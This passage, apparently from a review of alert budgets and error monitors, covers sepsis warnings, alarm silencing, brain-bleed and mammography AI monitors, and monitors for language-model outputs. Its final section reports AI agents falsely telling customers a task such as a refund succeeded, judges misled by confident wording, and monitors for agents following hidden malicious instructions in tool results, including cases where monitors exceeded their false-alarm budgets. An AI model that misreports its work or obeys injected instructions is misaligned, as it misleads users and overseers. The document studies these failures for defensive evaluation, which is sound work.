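| Oregon | 6.4% | about 15% | 26% | 60 | 29 |
| Emory | 3.5% | about 8% | 25% | 24 | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | about 5% | 20% | 43 | 35 |

At the same sensitivity, the old version had a precision of 7% to 14%, so the new one finds as many cases with roughly half the flags. The new version's performance still varies widely between hospitals. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory could catch the same share with a cut-off of 37, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could get far too many alerts or far too few.

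The two measures of workload differ because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Precision per encounter counts a patient once, however often the score passes the cut-off. The evaluations column treats each high score as a separate alert and counts the alert as correct only if sepsis follows within four hours. At Michigan, staff would evaluate about eight flagged patients for each one who developed sepsis at some point, but 69 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within four hours.

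Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap at three hospitals near Boston. Precision was 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The area under the curve fell from 0.86 per stay to 0.62 per prediction. They used the version of the model without local tuning, which may partly explain the weak result. A buyer who sets a flag budget from per-patient or per-document figures should check how often the monitor will rescore each patient or document.

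### Why fewer alerts can help more patients

Neither of these 2026 studies measured whether the alerts changed treatment or survival. The model ran silently at the Boston hospitals, so clinicians there never saw its scores. In the other study, alerts that preceded sepsis came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before it, depending on the site, but a patient benefits from that time only if someone acts on the alert.

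Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. One system catches 32 of them with a precision of 13%, which takes about 246 flags. A stricter system catches 24 with a precision of 25%, which takes 96. If staff respond promptly to 40% of the true alerts from the first system and 60% from the second, they treat about 13 patients early with the first and 14 with the second. Staff treat more patients early with the stricter system whenever its response rate is more than a third higher than the first system's, and they have 150 fewer flags to evaluate.

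An alert also helps little if doctors have already recognised the illness. Of the patients with sepsis in the 2021 test, only 7% were both flagged by the Epic model and not given timely antibiotics. By that measure, the model could add even less than its sensitivity of 33% suggests.

TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, asks clinicians to evaluate each alert and record whether they suspect sepsis. In research published in 2022, it identified 82% of sepsis cases at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. After adjusting for severity, Adams and colleagues found that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among patients whose alert nobody confirmed that quickly. We can't treat this difference as the effect of installing TREWS, because clinicians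 decided which alerts to confirm and may have been slower when symptoms were unclear or the ward was busy.

COMPOSER, a sepsis warning system used at the University of California San Diego, withholds alerts for patients who are too unlike those in its training data. In 2024, Boussina and colleagues reported on 6,217 patients with sepsis treated in two emergency departments before and after the system was introduced. After its introduction, deaths in hospital were 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from earlier trends. This is more direct evidence of benefit than an accuracy test, but other changes in care over the same period could have contributed to the difference.

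TREWS also shows that a system can have both high sensitivity and a high response rate. No study described here randomly assigned hospitals to a sensitive system or a strict one, so the case for fewer alerts rests on the arithmetic and on evidence that people respond less to imprecise alarms. Earlier detection does not guarantee better outcomes. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies and found that wearable monitors consistently helped staff notice deterioration sooner, but results for length of stay and transfers to intensive care were mixed.

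### Graded flags in Kenyan clinics

Some systems flag clinicians' decisions. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, looked for unusual drug and test orders after heart surgery and had experts judge 222 of the resulting alerts. The share the experts considered worth raising ranged from 25% to 66% and was highest for the most unusual orders.

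AI Consult, developed by the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health with OpenAI, uses a language model to check a clinician's notes and decisions during the visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read about, and red for a possible safety problem that the clinician must view before continuing. The clinician still makes the final decision. Only red alerts interrupt the clinician, whereas many drug-alert systems also interrupt for minor problems.

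Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. In a sample of visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. How patients said they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The way Penda introduced the tool made a large difference. At first, clinicians with the tool ended about 35% to 40% of visits with a red signal unresolved, as did clinicians without it, whose signals the software recorded but didn't display. Showing the flags had achieved little by itself. Penda then used coaching, feedback and support from colleagues to encourage clinicians to act on the signals. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. The comparison can't separate the effect of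 the colours from that of the coaching, so a team that copied only the colours might not see the same drop.

### Silencing repeated alarms

A patient whose condition stays abnormal can set off the same alarm many times. A system can stay silent for a fixed period after the first alarm. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (Handler, Feied and Gillam, 2022) calls this snoozing. In the paper's worked example, a model makes a prediction every ten minutes and raises eight alarms around two real events. Only the first correct alarm for each event is useful, so six alarms are unwanted. A 40-minute silence after each alarm leaves three alarms, one of them unwanted, and the system still catches both events.

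They also tested the idea on a public set of blood-pressure readings, with a model that predicted high pressure in the next 24 hours. With a 24-hour silence, unwanted alarms fell from 23 to 11, and the model still caught half of the events. But the sample was tiny, since the reported percentages imply that the model caught only about five events in each case.

The Boston sepsis study illustrates the risk of silencing alerts automatically. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the area under the curve dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts silenced the system just before some patients developed sepsis. An hour-by-hour analysis can exaggerate this loss, since it may count a muted alert against the system even when staff had already responded to an earlier one. But if a nurse rightly dismissed the first alert,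 an eight-hour silence could hide a later, correct one.

As an alternative that reduces this risk, Handler and colleagues propose ending the silence early if the model makes a more confident prediction. An office could apply the same rule to an AI system that revises a document several times. The monitor would flag a doubtful claim once, then not flag it again unless its score became markedly worse. A new error elsewhere in the document would still get its own flag.

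Filtering alarms with a second model risks suppressing real ones. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, trained a model to recognise false heart-rhythm alarms and tested it on 498 recordings. It screened out 288 of the 340 false alarms, but also 65 of the 158 true ones, so about 18% of the alarms it removed were real. The filter avoids only 4.4 false alarms for each true alarm it suppresses, a poor trade-off when the missed event could be a cardiac arrest. Ramachandran considers the model unfit for use on its own.

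### An alert budget for low blood pressure during surgery

*Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (Zhao, 2026) sets an alert budget and measures how many episodes of low blood pressure a model can catch within it. Every five minutes, the model uses a patient's recent blood pressure to forecast how far and for how long it will fall below a set level in the next 15 minutes. Zhao allowed at most 0.25 false alerts per hour, chose the cut-off that caught the most episodes within that limit in one group of patients, and then tested the same cut-off on 506 others.

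Zhao compared three rules for turning the same forecasts into alerts:

| Rule | Episodes caught | Precision | False alerts per hour | All alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert when the score passes the cut-off | 13.4% | 9.7% | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Alert only after two high scores in a row | 16.3% | 14.3% | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Keep the alert on until the score falls below half the cut-off | 13.8% | 11.7% | 0.19 | 0.45 |

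Waiting for a second high score before alerting caught more episodes with fewer alerts in total. A single high score may be a brief fluctuation, so requiring confirmation allowed a more lenient cut-off within the same budget. Still, the best rule missed five episodes in six. In a slightly different version of the model with similar results, the median warning came six minutes before the drop in pressure. Zhao concludes that the results do not support a claim of reliable early warning.

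The budget also counts only false alerts, meaning those not followed by a new episode. It leaves out duplicates and alerts during an episode that has already begun. Under the simplest rule, these made up about 60% of all alerts. An anaesthetist would get an alert about every two hours, although the budget appears to allow one false alert every four hours. The running example's budget of 48 flags a day, by contrast, includes true flags and repeats.

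This was a retrospective test on data from one hospital, and no anaesthetist received the alerts. Its method is still useful for choosing an error monitor because it compares alert rules at a workload agreed in advance.

### Why before-and-after studies can't isolate the flag rate

Observing systems in clinical use can show whether staff respond under real pressure and whether patients do better, neither of which a short laboratory task can establish. But hospitals seldom change only the number of alarms, so it is hard to tell which part of a change was responsible for the results.

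*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes a project to halve a common type of oxygen alarm, from 14 to 7 per patient per hour. The team adjusted the alarm limits, changed the delay before an alarm sounded and tried a new sensor. If nurses had then responded faster, the reason could have been fewer alarms, better quality in those that remained or the attention the project drew to the problem.

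Training alone can change behaviour. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* compared two groups of nurses using the same alarm-management practices, one of which also received a reminder to follow them. Response times in that group fell by about 15% to 23%. A hospital that cut its alarms and retrained its nurses in the same month could easily attribute an improvement to the wrong change.

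Even a hospital that changed only the cut-off would have trouble interpreting the result. A stricter cut-off usually produces fewer flags with higher precision, and laboratory experiments show that precision alone affects how people respond. An organisation could isolate the effect of the number of flags by keeping the cut-off fixed and randomly varying how many outputs each reviewer covers. A reviewer responsible for 500 outputs would get about half as many flags as one responsible for 1,000, with the same average precision. If the reviewer with 1,000 outputs corrected a smaller share of the true flags, the difference would reflect the heavier load rather than lower precision.

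## Tests of monitors for medical imaging AI

A monitor for imaging AI flags the AI system's readings, whereas bedside alarms and sepsis warnings flag patients. Researchers can therefore test the monitor on stored scans whose correct diagnoses they already know. These tests measure the monitor well, but they don't include radiologists responding to its flags.

### Five models that check a brain-bleed detector

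Fang and colleagues at Stanford published the final version of their Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) in October 2025. It checks AI systems that detect intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) on CT scans. Hospitals usually buy these detectors as black boxes that output "bleed" or "no bleed", with no access to their training data or inner workings. EMM needs only this output from the detector, which it compares with the outputs of five neural networks, each trained separately for the same task and run on the same scan. EMM's score is the number of networks that agree with the detector, from zero to five.

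The networks learned from 18,370 scans released for a 2019 competition. Fang and colleagues then tested EMM on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. The main test used a commercial detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. By the paper's counts, the detector found 783 of the bleeds (60%) and wrongly reported a bleed on 60 of the 1,604 scans without one. Nine out of ten of its 592 errors were missed bleeds.

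Other detectors have the opposite weakness, with more false findings than missed bleeds. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports on three AI services in routine use. One missed 15 bleeds in 1,200 scans but raised 153 false findings. Monitor cut-offs that suit one product may therefore work poorly for another, even if both products do the same job.

EMM uses different cut-offs for positive and negative readings:

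| Detector's reading | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All 5 networks agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleed | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agrees |

The decreased-confidence label is the flag, a suggestion that the radiologist set aside the detector's answer and examine the scan as usual. Fang and colleagues chose the cut-offs with feedback from expert radiologists, based on how accurate the detector was at each level of agreement. They wanted its accuracy to be significantly above average in the first group and significantly below average in the last. They describe no separate set of scans for choosing the cut-offs, so the results may somewhat overstate the monitor's performance.

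### Results at three levels of prevalence

Bleeds were much more common in the test collection than in most hospital departments, so Fang and colleagues resampled the scans to imitate places where 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show a bleed. At their own institution, bleeds appeared in about 35% of scans for inpatients, 9% for outpatients and 6.5% for emergency patients, so the 5% results are the most relevant to its emergency department.

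The researchers reported two numbers for each case. The relative accuracy gain is the percentage by which accuracy rises after radiologists review the flagged scans, assuming they always read those scans correctly. The false-alarm figure is the percentage of scans flagged even though the detector was correct. The last three columns of the table are calculated from these numbers and the detector's error counts.

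| Detector's reading | Scans with a bleed | Relative accuracy gain | False alarms | True flags per 1,000 scans | False flags per 1,000 scans | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8.4 | 8.9 | 49% |
| Bleed | 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 9.8 | 4.5 | 69% |
| Bleed | 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 11.3 | 1.4 | 89% |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 22.9 | 11 | 68% |
| No bleed | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11.4 | 13 | 47% |
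| No bleed | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 3.7 | 14 | 21% |

The two reported percentages have different denominators. In *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, Larson, one of EMM's developers, told Carey that accuracy here essentially means the share of positive readings, or of negative readings, that are right. The false alarm rate must be a percentage of all scans, because otherwise the figures don't fit a monitor that behaves the same way at all three prevalences. Under this interpretation, EMM flags about 32% of the detector's false findings and 19% of its missed bleeds.

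Across positive and negative readings, EMM flags about 51 per 1,000 scans at 30% prevalence, 39 at 15% and 30 at 5%. At 5% prevalence, the detector is wrong on 5.6% of scans, close to the base rate in the running example. EMM has a sensitivity of 27%, a false-alarm rate of 1.6% and a precision of 49% at that prevalence, compared with 45%, 2% and 54% for the strict setting. So a real monitor can achieve precision close to that of the strict setting, though this one catches far fewer errors.

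### What the comparison of gains and false alarms assumes

Fang and colleagues judged EMM by whether the accuracy gain exceeded the false-alarm figure. For positive readings, the gain was much larger at every prevalence. For negative readings, they considered the trade-off favourable only at 30% prevalence. In their results, however, the gain was also slightly larger at 15%, and smaller only at 5%.

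This rule implicitly sets how many corrections are needed for each false flag. The relative gain is the number of corrections divided by the number of readings of the same kind that were already correct. At 5% prevalence, the detector correctly reads about 914 of every 1,000 scans as clear, so the gain exceeds the false-alarm figure only if the monitor produces more than 0.91 corrections per false flag. The rule therefore treats a missed bleed and a false flag as about equally bad, which implies a threshold probability of 48%.

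The same rule implies a much lower threshold for positive readings, about 3%. Only about 30 scans in 1,000 are correctly read as bleeds, so one correction outweighs 34 false flags. At this prevalence, correcting a false finding counts about 30 times as much under the rule as finding a missed bleed. Few doctors would choose that ratio, since an untreated bleed can be fatal.

With a 10% threshold, EMM's flags on negative readings are worth reviewing at all three prevalences. Even at 5% prevalence, EMM raises 3.7 true flags and 14 false ones per 1,000 scans, which gives a precision of 21% and a net benefit of 3.7 − 14/9, or about 2.1 per 1,000 scans. Stanford HAI's policy brief, by EMM's developers, concludes that false alarms often outweigh the improvements for negative readings when bleeds are rare. At 5% prevalence, that would be true only for a hospital willing to review fewer than about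 four false flags to find one missed bleed. The conclusion could still hold if radiologists failed to correct many of the readings that EMM rightly flagged.

The paper also warns that a looser cut-off would burden radiologists with unnecessary reviews. The loosest option would flag every negative reading unless all five networks agree with it. The table shows, from the paper's counts, what this would add to the current flags.

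| Scans with a bleed | Extra flags per 1,000 scans | Missed bleeds among them | Marginal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 365 | 72 | 20% |
| 15% | 392 | 36 | 9% |
| 5% | 411 | 12 | 3% |

At a 10% threshold, the extra flags would be worth reviewing at 30% prevalence, if the department had time for them, but not at 15% or 5%. A hospital willing to check 50 scans to find one more bleed has a threshold of 2% and would want the extra flags even at 5% prevalence. An intermediate cut-off, such as flagging when no more than one network agrees, could provide some of the benefit with much less work.

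### Errors that the monitor shares with the detector

EMM gave its increased-confidence label to 138 of the detector's 592 errors (23%) because all five networks agreed with the wrong reading. These were 117 of the 532 missed bleeds (22%) and 21 of the 60 false findings (35%). Fang and colleagues describe this as a small percentage of cases, and it is just under 5% of all 2,919 scans, including those the detector read correctly.

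At 5% prevalence, the detector would miss about 20 bleeds in 1,000 scans. EMM would flag 3.7 of them, leave 12 in the similar-confidence group, and label 4.4 as increased confidence. A missed bleed would therefore be slightly more likely to get the increased-confidence label than a flag. The label is still informative, because fewer than 1% of the negative readings that carry it would be wrong, compared with 2.2% of all negative readings.

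Five networks offer less protection than they appear to if they misread the same scans. If each network independently had an even chance of repeating an error by the detector, all five would repeat it only about 3% of the time. The scans that all five misread showed very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. In a separate analysis of 281 scans, of which 210 showed a bleed, the size of the bleed was the strongest predictor of full agreement on those 210. Agreement therefore partly measures how obvious a bleed is, and a monitor based on it is weakest on the faint bleeds that a radiologist may also miss.

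The networks also learned from the same scans and had related designs. Adding more networks improved EMM at first, but on one of the two measures the benefit levelled off at four networks. Fang and colleagues suggest training on artificially generated difficult cases, which might help more than adding another similar network. They don't know whether the commercial detector had learned from the same competition scans. If it had, that could be another source of shared errors.

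A second commercial product might make a more independent monitor. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three bleed detectors on 3,902 scans from a Swedish emergency hospital, 176 of which showed a bleed. The radiologists who first read the scans missed 24 bleeds. The table treats two of the detectors as monitors of those radiologists.

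| Detector | Share of all bleeds found | Share found of those the first radiologist missed | Precision as a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc | 90% | 17 of 24 (71%) | 30% to 49% |
| An anonymous product | 64% | 3 of 24 (13%) | 3% to 4% |

The precision figures are ranges because Järlevi and colleagues don't report how often a detector and a radiologist raised the same false finding. Both products were less sensitive to the bleeds that the radiologist had missed than to bleeds overall, and the drop was much larger for the anonymous product. At its overall sensitivity of 64%, it would have found about 15 of the 24 missed bleeds, but it found 3. At a 10% threshold, only Aidoc would be worth using as a monitor.

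The researchers treated a scan as clear if both radiologists and all three detectors had read it as clear, and reviewed only the other 385 scans. A bleed that all five missed would therefore count as a correct negative reading, and only an audit of the unflagged scans could reveal it.

Agreement between two readers can be an advantage. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out* (2026) analyses an AI system that removes clear-looking scans from a radiologist's workload. In that setting, results improve if the AI system and the radiologist agree more on scans with disease and less on scans without it. The opposite holds when the AI system is used to rule disease in, which is closer to what a monitor for missed bleeds does. Such a monitor adds most when it finds bleeds that the first reader misses, and when its false alarms fall on scans that the first reader also wrongly flagged, where they create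 no extra work.

A monitor can also miss errors more often in some patient groups than in others. Stanford HAI's brief reports that EMM's performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training scans included too few people from some groups or didn't match the test population. A hospital should therefore measure how many errors the monitor catches within each large patient group, because a good overall figure could hide a poor result for one group.

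### A later monitor for several products

The same Stanford laboratory has since developed a monitor intended for several imaging products, so that a hospital wouldn't need a new set of networks for each task. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* previewed the work before a conference presentation by Gonzalez. The team trained a general model on CT scans and the radiologists' written reports. This model converts each scan into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how far that list is from the lists for clear scans that the product read correctly. A scan far from these examples is more likely to contain something the product missed.

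The published results cover one bleed detector, which missed 206 of 567 bleeds in the test scans, a sensitivity of 64%. Adding the monitor raised sensitivity to 75% with one cut-off and 81% with a looser one. The team chose the cut-offs on separate validation scans, which makes the result more trustworthy than if they had tuned them on the test scans.

These gains are about 60 and 100 additional bleeds, but the preview describes the rise in false positives only as moderate. The looser cut-off found about 34 more bleeds than the stricter one, so at a 10% threshold it would be better only if it added fewer than about 300 false flags. The preview doesn't show how many errors the new monitor shares with the detector or whether it works equally well for other products.

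### A zone of readings for human review

A hospital can also use the AI system's own risk score, if the product provides one, to decide which readings need review. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SA-ROC that divides scores into three zones. The AI system may escalate high-scoring scans (the rule-in zone) and set aside low-scoring ones (the rule-out zone) by itself. A person reviews the scans in between (the gray zone).

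The hospital sets two reliability targets, the minimum share of rule-in cases that have the disease and the minimum share of rule-out cases that are free of it. Software then searches past cases for the widest rule-in and rule-out zones that meet both targets. The hospital can instead fix one target and the size of the gray zone, which serves as a flag budget, and the software finds the best value for the other target.

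Kim and colleagues tested two commercial mammography products on 1,000 scans, 400 of which showed cancer. The first had the higher area under the curve, 0.928 against 0.882. But when neither product was allowed to clear a scan that showed cancer, the first cleared 167 scans and the second 290. With targets below 95%, the first left fewer scans for people to review.

Meeting a 100% target on the scans used to set the boundary does not guarantee that every future cancer will stay out of the rule-out zone. Kim and colleagues describe no separate test set, and the boundary depends on a single scan, the cancer with the lowest score. Even if future patients closely resembled those in the study, the data would be compatible with up to about 0.75% of future cancers falling into that zone. The researchers acknowledge that very high targets depend on few cases and can be unstable.

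The targets also depend on prevalence, which was 40% in this collection and is far lower in ordinary screening. If 95% of the scans in a rule-in zone show cancer at 40% prevalence, only about 22% would at 1% prevalence, given the same cut-off and the same detection and false-alarm rates. Kim and colleagues simulated this problem and recommend setting the zones with local data.

A third weakness is that the software checks the average reliability of a whole zone, which is like measuring overall rather than marginal precision. A large number of easy cases can therefore hide a poor group at the zone's edge. Suppose the 400 lowest-scoring scans contain no cancers and the next 30 contain four. All 430 could go into a rule-out zone with a 99% target, because 99.1% of them are free of cancer. But 13% of the last 30 scans show cancer, so a hospital with a 10% threshold for review should have a radiologist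 read them.

SA-ROC also summarises the gray zone by multiplying the share of healthy patients not ruled out by the share of diseased patients not ruled in. In one simulation, two models both had an area under the curve of 0.960, but at the strictest setting this product was 0.709 for one and 0.344 for the other. The product doesn't measure workload, because it ignores prevalence and drops to zero if the system rules in every diseased patient, even if many healthy patients still need review. To plan staffing, a hospital needs the percentage of scans in the gray zone, which Kim and colleagues also plot.

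Unlike EMM, SA-ROC includes no second opinion on the AI system's score. If the system gives a scan with cancer a very low score, the scan goes into the rule-out zone and no person looks at it.

### What stored scans can't show about radiologists

Fang and colleagues present EMM as a way to reduce radiologists' mental workload, but no radiologist used its labels in the test. They calculated the corrections by assuming that radiologists correctly resolve every flagged scan. Järlevi and colleagues likewise assume that radiologists who work with a detector accept all its true findings and dismiss all its false ones.

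People don't correct every error an AI system makes. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports how often second readers corrected an AI system's false findings on mammograms. They corrected 63% of those caused by large benign calcium deposits, 46% of those caused by small ones and 21% of those caused by benign masses. These readers had no error monitor, and flags might have helped them correct more, but the figures still make it hard to defend the assumption that reviewers correct 100% of errors.

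Radiologists might also have found some of the flagged bleeds without the monitor, so EMM should be compared with a radiologist who already has the detector, not with the detector alone. In the Swedish study, the first radiologist found 86% of the bleeds without AI. At 5% prevalence, 21% of EMM's flags on negative readings point to a missed bleed. With a 10% threshold, those flags are worth reviewing only if at least 47% of the true ones change the final diagnosis. With a 2% threshold, about one in ten would be enough.

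The increased-confidence label could do harm if radiologists read those scans less carefully. Suppose that, without EMM, radiologists would find 60% of the bleeds the detector missed, and that with it they would find all of the flagged ones. At 5% prevalence, the flags would help them find 1.5 more bleeds per 1,000 scans. The label would wrongly appear on 4.4 bleeds per 1,000 scans, and if radiologists found only 26% of those instead of 60%, they would miss as many extra bleeds as the flags helped them find. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial changed their decisions when they saw a message that the AI system was deferring to them, so it would be unsafe to assume that labels have no such effect.

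Kim and colleagues compared radiologists' readings with SA-ROC's zones. Radiologists were least accurate on scans in the rule-out zone, where they raised many false suspicions. But these were the original readings of the stored mammograms, made without the zones, so they can't show whether knowing that a scan was in the rule-out zone would lead radiologists to drop false suspicions, or correct ones as well.

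None of these studies timed reviews of flagged scans either, so a hospital can't convert their flag counts into hours without a pilot. Review time may vary from flag to flag. Many of the false findings in the Swedish study were artefacts or normal structures that a radiologist could often dismiss easily, while a faint shadow might require a second opinion.

A pilot could randomly assign scans to be read with or without the monitor's labels and record the final diagnosis and reading time for both flagged and unflagged scans. It could also compare ways of showing the labels. Kim and colleagues suggest hiding the AI system's safety status until the radiologist asks for it, requiring a provisional diagnosis first or adding a short delay.

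## Tests of monitors for language-model outputs

Several studies from 2026 measured how many errors a monitor for language models catches when it may flag only a limited share of outputs. They used stored outputs and, like the imaging studies, involved no reviewers. But most report results at a stated flag rate or false-alarm budget, which is what an organisation with a fixed number of review hours needs.

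### Agents that wrongly report success

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as changing a flight booking. Sometimes it tells the customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and studied it in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The databases showed 8,146 real successes and 616 false ones. The test of monitors excluded the other failures, in which the agent admitted the problem or its final message was ambiguous. The base rate of false success in the remaining conversations was 7.0%.

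One monitor was a small classifier trained on labelled conversations. It used the words and word pairs in the text and took about a millisecond per conversation. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Flag rate | False successes caught | Precision | Marginal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 28% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 12% |

With a 10% threshold, even the step from a 10% to a 20% flag rate would be worthwhile, though only just.

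The other monitors were language-model judges, which read the conversation and estimate whether the agent completed the task. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 given the conversation without the agent's final message, caught 13% of false successes at a 10% flag rate, and 58% of its flags were correct.

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the judges' test set was nearly balanced, with their figures implying a base rate of about 45%. At that base rate, flagging 10% of conversations can catch at most 22% of the false successes, so 13% is better than it looks. The precision of 58%, however, is only modestly better than the 45% expected from flagging at random. If the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stayed the same at a 7% base rate, it would catch about 16% of false successes at a 10% flag rate, with a precision of about 11%. The trained detector would still catch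 more than four times as many.

The 72% probably also overstates the detector's performance. The detector's results at the three flag rates imply an area under the curve above 0.9, which fits Advani's tests in which the training and test conversations shared tasks. On unseen tasks the area was about 0.83, which would mean catching about 45% of false successes at a 10% flag rate if the scores followed normal distributions. The area was only about 0.7 when the detector was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

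The judges failed partly because they took confident language as evidence that the task was complete. They rated conversations that ended with a claim of success as more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what the database showed. An organisation that can check the agent's claim against the database should do that first, because looking for the refund there is more reliable than any analysis of the text.

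A newer judge also did poorly in *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests monitors that score an agent's run after every step and warn of failure within the next few steps. The table shows average precision across all cut-offs. On this measure, random scoring would get the base rate, which here is the share of scored moments that come within three steps of a failed ending.

| Type of task | Base rate | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | Trained monitor |
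|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Customer service | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Coding | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Command line | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The judge scored only 200 sampled moments per type of task and had no training examples, while the trained monitors learned from thousands of runs on the same tasks. The comparison therefore supports training on local records where an organisation has them, but it doesn't show how either kind of monitor would do on new tasks.

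### Internal states and stated confidence in financial answers

A monitor can also use signals from the model that produced the answer. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested this on about 6,100 questions that require finding figures in a company's filings and calculating a result. Three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, got 30% to 40% of the answers wrong.

Wang measured stated confidence by showing each model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and using the relative weight the model gave to "true". The alternative was a probe, a simple classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong. It reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while writing the answer. The table shows the share of wrong answers each monitor caught and the most any monitor could catch at that budget.

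| Model and share wrong | Monitor | 10% budget | 20% budget | 30% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 30% | Stated confidence | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| | Probe | 27% | 45% | 58% |
| | Upper limit | 33% | 66% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | Stated confidence | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| | Probe | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| | Upper limit | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 32% | Stated confidence | 18% | 32% | 44% |
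| | Probe | 26% | 44% | 58% |
| | Upper limit | 31% | 63% | 94% |

For Llama, the probe's small advantage disappeared when stated confidence was combined with the probabilities the model gave to its own words. For the other two models, the probe still caught more errors than that combination.

The probe was most useful for answers that were wrong even though the model gave the same answer in eight further attempts. At a 20% budget, it caught 40% of these confident errors for Qwen, 26% for Llama and 33% for Gemma, while stated confidence caught 23%, 7% and 22%. The probe's advantage was largest for wrong calculations and wrong signs. A reviewer with the filing at hand can often correct these, which helps an office that ranks flags by how fixable the errors are.

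A probe needs access to the model's activations, so customers who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't use one. It also must be retrained for each task. When Wang trained the probe on one set of financial questions and tested it on another, the area under the curve fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and the probe usually did worse than the confidence signals.

### False-alarm budgets in use

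The results so far are for monitors that flag a fixed share of outputs. Many developers instead set a target false-alarm rate. They score a calibration set of past outputs and choose a cut-off that only, say, 10% of the correct outputs score above. In use, the false-alarm rate can be higher or lower than the target.

Huang and colleagues counted a warning as a false alarm if the run went on to succeed, and the budget was 10% of successful runs. Of 72 trained monitors, 41 exceeded this budget on the test runs. Most did so only slightly, and the highest average for any setting was 13.1%. When a cut-off aims at exactly 10%, about half of monitors should exceed the budget by chance, even if nothing has changed since calibration. An organisation that treats 10% as a ceiling should therefore aim for a lower rate.

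A monitor can also use none of its budget. Huang and colleagues tried a simplified monitor that assigns each moment in a run to one of a limited number of states, each with its own risk. Of the 48 versions they trained, 25 raised no alarm on any test run, including all 12 versions for web browsing. Too many successful calibration runs had passed through the riskiest state, so allowing alarms in that state would have broken the 10% budget, and there was no riskier state to set the cut-off at. These 25 versions met the budget with a false-alarm rate of zero, but their sensitivity was also zero.

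The main monitor gives finer scores and did not have this problem. But any monitor with few possible scores can have it, including one that counts how many networks in an imaging ensemble agree. If the riskiest group is too large for the budget, an office can flag a random sample of that group.

Calibration can fail more seriously when the outputs in use differ from those in the calibration set. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors on an agent that reads web pages, messages and other tool results, some of which contain hidden malicious instructions. The monitors predicted whether the agent would follow those instructions. Each test case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. Gao set the cut-offs with a safety margin intended to keep the false-alarm rate below 10% with 95% confidence.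 On the test cases, two monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same mix, a rate that high would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring.

The average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between types of task. At the 5% setting, a monitor that used only the visible text had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the Slack messaging app.

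Meeting a strict budget requires a minimum number of calibration outputs. The strictest cut-off an organisation can take from past scores is the highest score among its correct outputs. If it has n correct outputs, the chance that none is in the top-scoring 5% of all correct outputs is 0.95ⁿ. This chance first drops below 5% at n = 59, so an organisation with fewer correct outputs cannot be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is under 5%. A 10% budget requires 29 correct outputs and a 2% budget requires 149. These minimums are for the strictest possible cut-off, which may catch very few errors. In one of Gao's four tests, only 23 suitable calibration cases were available, so the planned procedure set no cut-off.

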